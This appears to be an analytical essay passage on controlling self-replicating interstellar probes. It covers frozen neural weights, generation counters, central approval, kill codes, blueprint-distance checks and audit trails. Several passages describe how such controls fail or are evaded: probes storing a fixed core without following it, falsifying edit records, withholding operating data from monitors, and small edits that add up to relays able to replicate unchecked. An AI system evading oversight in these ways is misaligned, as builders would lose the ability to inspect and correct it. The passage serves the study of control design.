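To reduce the risk of the probes' goals changing, the builders could finish improving the probes' minds before launch and let travelling probes redesign only equipment such as furnaces and wiring. This would avoid repeated changes to the part of the probe that interprets its goals, though the probe would still have to decide how those goals apply to whatever it finds.

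## Engineering limits on what adapted probes pass on

Even if builders freeze the probes' minds before launch, daughter probes can inherit redesigned furnaces, stored records and anything else their parents have acquired. Some engineers would block this inheritance too. That would make a fleet easier to predict, but it could remove abilities that a probe needs in a star system nobody has seen.

### Learning, memory and exchange

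Freitas and Merkle list a dozen design choices that affect whether a self-replicating machine can evolve. For a probe that adapts, the most important are whether it can learn from its environment, whether it can pass stored information to its offspring, and whether it can exchange instructions with other kinds of machine. They judge a machine less safe as its sources of information become more diverse and the memories it passes on become more versatile, and safer if it can't exchange instructions with other kinds of machine.

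They aim to suppress heritable variation, but each of these abilities can supply or spread it even when copying is perfect. If a probe learns to extract metal from poor ore, it must be able to hand the method down before its descendants can benefit and selection can favour them. Exchange would let another lineage combine the method with its own faster launcher, so neither lineage would have to invent both. Merkle argued in 1989 that engineers should leave sex out of artificial replicators for much the same reason. Even bacteria swap DNA, and he considered this critical to their ability to evolve.

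Freitas and Merkle also expect evolvable machines to gain new abilities faster than centrally planned ones, which would tempt people to build them.

The instructions can describe the finished machine or list the steps for building it. Von Neumann preferred a list of steps, but Freitas and Merkle would avoid one because it helps evolution. Small edits to such a list can have effects of any size, since a change to an early step can alter everything after it, while a change to a late step may only adjust a detail. Freitas and Merkle would also give up von Neumann's universal constructor, which could build any machine described to it. A probe whose workshop could make only the parts on a fixed list could still reproduce, but it couldn't build the aluminium design, however good its software.

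These restrictions make sense for a factory on Earth, where engineers can shut the machines down, redesign them and start again. A distant probe has no engineers to do this, so every restriction also removes a way for it to cope with problems.

### Fixed circuits that still need adjusting

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben, a computer scientist who works on robots that evolve, propose several layers of control for a self-replicating machine that would build industry on the Moon. They first sort populations of machines into four kinds.

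| | Central production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Conventional factory | Self-replicators that don't vary |
| Varying copies | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

EvoSphere is Eiben's scheme for evolving robots under supervision. The robots' digital designs can mix and vary freely, but only one production centre can turn a design into a robot, so closing the centre halts evolution. Ellery and Eiben consider central production the most aggressive safeguard, but reject it as impractical because it gives up most of the appeal of self-replication. They choose self-replicators that don't vary, and most of their other safeguards are meant to prevent variation. A probe fleet that redesigns itself belongs with the self-replicators that evolve, even if it never makes a copying error.

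Those safeguards include error correction and fixed neural weights. The machine's computer would be a network of artificial neurons printed as electrical circuits, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Engineers would set the weights by training the network beforehand. The machine couldn't change them afterwards, so it couldn't learn. Ellery and Eiben had tried the idea with two neurons, which steered a small robot around obstacles. The machines would also have receivers but no transmitters, to stop them pooling their computing power.

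Two further safeguards depend on supplies that people could cut off: sodium and chlorine from Earth, and metals from a central mine at the Moon's south pole. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, accepts that neither safeguard would work for an interstellar probe, but that error correction would.

Ellery and Eiben call fixed weights a quandary. Printed circuits never come out exactly alike, so each one needs small changes to its weights before it behaves as intended, but circuitry that can adjust weights can also learn. One solution would be to allow adjustment only before a daughter starts work, using test signals with known correct responses, and then lock the weights. The parent would still have to build the test equipment, and the lineage could inherit a slight error in it, like the fault in Phoenix's robot arm.

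*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) relies on precise measurement and calibration to keep manufacturing accurate over generations. Calibration would work best with a standard that no probe has to manufacture, such as the wavelength of light from a particular element.

Ellery and Eiben also consider allowing some learning and evolution but steering both. Engineers could give a network built-in knowledge before it learns, or choose a fitness score that favours the right designs. Ellery had helped evolve a planetary rover's chassis in a simulation that scored each design by how hard it could pull. But a free self-replicator has no supervising program to apply such a score, and how to build one in remains an open question. Ellery and Eiben doubt that full control is possible, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because "it offers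 an illusion of control where there is none".

Taken literally, this warning is too strong. They concede that their error correction might only slow evolution, and a safeguard that delays a runaway by thousands of generations is still worth having. But the warning does apply to a fleet that redesigns itself. Every blueprint could pass its checksum while the survey disappeared from one design after another, and builders who watched only the checksums would think all was well.

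### Ellery's later position

In 2025 Ellery argued that error correction and a limit on the number of generations would together prevent probe lineages from diverging. One such limit, described in the 2022 paper, uses a tail of blank cells in each probe's memory. The probe physically removes one cell before each round of copying, its daughters receive the shortened tail, and the lineage stops when no cells remain.

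Ellery found a weakness in this counter. If a probe builds two daughters per round, it needs a second counter to stop it at two, and a fault in that second counter could allow unlimited replication, as happens in cancer. Ellery calculates that 24 rounds with two daughters each would produce 424 billion machines, more than enough for the galaxy.

With hops of 5 light years, though, a limit of 24 generations would let a lineage travel only 120 light years from home. A limit of 20,000, enough for the journey in Tipler's estimate, would leave plenty of time for selection. A probe that can redesign its daughters could also give them longer tails.

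According to the 2025 paper, a probe also needs capable artificial intelligence to function, with constraints to stop it doing harm. Such intelligence is hard to reconcile with the fixed circuits described in 2019. A machine that can work out how to mine an unfamiliar star system can probably also design a better furnace, and error correction wouldn't stop it from doing so.

### Five arrangements compared

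Builders therefore have to decide how much of a probe's adaptation its daughters may inherit. The table lists five arrangements, from least freedom to most, all with perfect copying.

| Arrangement | What is heritable | What selection can act on | What adaptation is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blueprint, flexible behaviour | The original blueprint | Differences between founding designs | Equipment the builders didn't foresee |
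| Local changes erased before reproduction | The original blueprint | Founding designs, and any changes that escape erasure | Each probe's inventions, which its daughters must repeat |
| Changes within preset ranges | The original design and its current settings | Settings, up to the ends of their ranges | Anything outside the ranges |
| Changes approved by a central authority | Approved designs | Differences between approved designs | Changes that can't wait for an answer |
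| Free redesign around a fixed core | Everything, with the core unchanged | Everything outside the core | Only what the core forbids |

A probe with a fixed blueprint can still cope with a copper-poor system by sifting more rock or following a standing instruction to use aluminium. But if the whole fleet started from one design, the only changes that accumulate over the generations are inherited manufacturing faults.

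Probes can be more inventive if they erase local changes before reproducing. One might design a furnace that extracts more copper and use it to build three standard daughters instead of two, then delete the design and send the daughters out with the original blueprint. The daughters may have to invent the same furnace again, and if this adds 50 years to a 1,000-year generation, the lineage slows by about 5 per cent. Erasure also has to cover more than the blueprint, because daughters that inherit their parent's mining records may be able to rebuild the furnace from them. This is why heritable memory matters so much in Freitas and Merkle's ratings.

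Preset ranges let a lineage keep a useful adjustment. Suppose the builders allow probes to use between 18 and 22 per cent of their resources for the survey. On the earlier figures for designs A and B, a probe that uses 18 per cent launches 2.05 daughters, compared with 2.0 for one that uses 20 per cent. If one probe in a thousand starts at 18 per cent and the rest at 20, the 18 per cent type makes up half the fleet after about 280 generations. Selection then takes the fleet to 18 per cent, the lowest share allowed. The survey gets a tenth less than it would at 20 per cent, but the builders can allow for this in advance. Probes can use aluminium wiring, however, only if the builders put aluminium on the list of materials.

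Central approval could allow any change that the authority accepts. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) describe such a system for robots that can reproduce only at a central facility. Staff there could inspect each digital design before building it and test each new robot before release. Eiben and colleagues warn that robots might evade monitoring by no longer sharing their operating data, and suggest a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. An authority overseeing distant probes would have less control, because the probes would determine which data it could inspect.

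Letting probes redesign everything outside a fixed core preserves the most adaptation and gives selection the most variation to act on. If the core limits each probe to three daughters but leaves out the survey, probes can still cut the survey from their designs to launch sooner. Eiben and colleagues call for new technology that combines unchangeable values with adaptable features, and for checks that each new robot still has those values.

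Ellery's 2022 paper suggests core rope memory as hardware for an unchanging program. A wire stores a 1 by passing through a magnetic ring and a 0 by passing around it, so nobody can change a digit without rewiring the memory. It stores only 2.5 million digits per cubic metre, so a short list of limits would fit more easily than a whole blueprint. The memory would protect the program only within a single probe, because the parent has to wire the daughter's memory and could wire in a different program.

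### Waiting for approval

A probe 1,000 light years from its controllers would need at least 2,000 years to get a change approved, 1,000 for the request to arrive and 1,000 for the reply. That is two generations under Kowald's assumptions.

The delays also add up. Suppose each probe requests approval on arrival and builds nothing until it hears back. With hops of 5 light years, a lineage would normally cover 1,000 light years in 200,000 years. The wait is 10 years at the first stop and 2,000 at the last. Together the waits add 201,000 years, which doubles the journey time. Over 10,000 light years, they add 20 million years to a journey of 2 million. A rival fleet that didn't wait would take nearly all the systems first.

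Probes could launch standard daughters immediately and save the adapted design for later, but by the time permission arrived, the standard daughters and their descendants might occupy the neighbouring systems. The builders could instead approve a range of changes before launch, but probes could then adapt only within that preset range. Or the builders could station authorities throughout the galaxy, so that a probe 10 light years from the nearest one would wait only 20 years for a reply. Those authorities would have to reproduce along with the fleet, and something would have to keep their standards from changing.

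The strictest kind of central control is the *broadcast architecture*, in which the machines carry no blueprint and follow instructions from a central computer. Freitas and Merkle choose it for their molecular assembler and call it inherently safe, because no machine can work alone. They acknowledge elsewhere that local control is more robust and adaptable. A probe 1,000 light years away would follow instructions sent 1,000 years earlier, and if it reported a problem with its ore, it would wait at least 2,000 years for an answer.

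Emergency shutdown has the same difficulty. Freitas and Merkle quote the rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest, which require a machine to cut power to its motion and weapons within one second of losing its control signal. A probe 1,000 light-years away would notice the loss 1,000 years late. If it then shut down permanently, the end of the builders' civilisation would also end the mission, but Wiley considers the ability to continue without their makers an advantage of self-replicating probes.

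### Deciding which differences to accept

If every probe must have the same blueprint, probes can easily recognise a forbidden one, because any difference from that blueprint identifies it. Once probes may adapt, they need a rule that accepts changes such as aluminium wiring but rejects the removal of a replication limit.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, examine what could happen when recognition fails. They imagine mutants that no longer recognise the original probes as their own kind and consume them as raw material. If x is the number of originals and y the number of these predators, then

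dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y + Bx

Here α is the originals' growth rate, β measures how fast predators destroy originals, and B is the rate at which originals turn into predators. Predators gain δxy from their prey. They also grow at rate A from ordinary materials and die at rate γ, where A is larger than γ.

Unlike foxes, which starve when they run out of rabbits, these predators can go back to mining asteroids, so their numbers keep rising. Once the number of predators, y, exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals decline towards extinction. This holds even if B is zero, meaning that the change to predator happened only once. A single designed change could therefore have the same effect as repeated mutation.

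However, the equations leave out distance. Wiley argues that predators would struggle to catch probes that keep moving outwards at top speed, because the predators also have to stop and reproduce. The model is more convincing for probes that share a star system than for probes spread across a galaxy.

Chen and colleagues discuss a safeguard that counts a probe as "self" if its design falls within a set range around the original. A new probe outside that range would trigger a kill code that shut it down or stopped it gathering materials. They advise against this because it links recognition to gathering materials, so one mutation might damage both and perhaps produce a predator that fed only on the original probes. They would keep the two systems separate and leave out the kill code. But they mainly want the population to keep growing, and they accept that mutants might replace the originals.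 Builders who care which probes survive have more reason to want a kill code, though they could still keep its software separate from the mining software.

For designed changes, defining the region of permitted designs is the larger problem, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Switching to aluminium might alter thousands of drawings and leave the mission intact, while raising the limit on daughter probes from three to three million alters only one number. A single measure of distance would reject the switch to aluminium and accept the higher limit, so the rule has to treat different parts of the blueprint differently.

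It also has to specify what each design is compared with. Suppose a design is acceptable if it lies within a distance D of the founders' blueprint. Two acceptable designs that have changed in opposite directions can then be as much as 2D apart. If each probe compared other probes with itself, the two might classify each other as dangerous mutants. They could avoid this by carrying the founders' blueprint and comparing every design with that.

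Probes could instead check only the fixed core. This is quick and allows for any amount of new equipment. But a matching checksum shows only that a probe has the right file, and a probe could store the core without following it. A record of past edits would help. The Foresight Institute's guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to write, recommend that replicating systems leave audit trails. A neighbour could then apply the recorded edits to the founders' blueprint and check whether the result matches the probe. It would have to inspect the probe as well, since a lineage could falsify the record to hide an edit.

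Wiley relies more on the probes' judgement than on any such rule. He argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and should easily recognise a daughter probe that was "severely and harmfully abnormal". As a test for prejudice against machines, he proposes that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer that consumes the galaxy, we shouldn't expect intelligent probes to do so either.

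This is a good answer to accidental damage, because a parent that knows what it meant to build can notice that it has built something else. With a designed change, however, the daughter is exactly what the parent meant to build, so there may be nothing abnormal to notice. Wiley's test is also less reassuring here. It is easy to imagine wise human colonists whose descendants, after thousands of generations, care more about settling new worlds than about their ancestors' survey, without any of them being severely abnormal by their parents' standards.

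### When small edits add up

Suppose a check allows a daughter to change its parent's survey budget by up to 2 per cent of the parent's figure. A budget that starts at 20 per cent of resources can fall to 19.6 per cent in one generation, which hardly matters. But if every generation makes the largest cut the check allows, the budget falls below 12 per cent, variant B's level, after 26 generations and below 1 per cent after 149.

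The budget would change much less if its changes had no consistent direction. If each generation were equally likely to raise or lower it by 2 per cent, most of the changes would cancel out, and after 149 generations a typical lineage's budget would still be around 16 to 26 per cent. Selection for more daughters pushes the budget in one direction, and so would designers who repeatedly looked for savings in the same place.

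Builders could limit either of the two distances in Luksha's classification. Limiting a probe's distance from its parent limits only the speed of change, whereas limiting its distance from the founder of its line caps the total. For example, if the founders' survey budget is 20 per cent and their descendants must stay within two percentage points of it, the budget can never fall below 18 per cent, no matter how many generations pass. This cap would also rule out larger changes that are harmless and useful.

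Combinations of settings are harder to control, because each setting can stay within its range while together they produce a probe that the builders would have forbidden. The builders could test the extremes before launch, but the number of cases grows quickly. Ten settings, each at its highest or lowest value, give 1,024 combinations, and 40 give more than a trillion. Unacceptable combinations could also lie between the extremes.

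Edits to equipment can combine in the same way. A fleet's core might limit each probe to three daughters but let it build any number of radio relays. One generation adds a workshop to the relays so that they can repair themselves. Another has them store a backup of the blueprint, and a later one lets them copy the backup in case it is damaged. Each edit makes the relays more reliable. By the end, a relay has a constructor, a copier, an instruction and a computer to control them, which are the four components of von Neumann's self-replicating machine. It could build probes without counting as a daughter.

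Freitas and Merkle advise against instructions that can grow longer and warn that parts with several unrelated functions make added complexity more likely. Those restrictions would make such a relay less likely, but they would also rule out many useful repairs and inventions. Comparing each edit with a list of forbidden changes wouldn't catch the relay, because no single edit enables the relay to reproduce. To catch it, the probe would have to work out what the whole design could do before building it.
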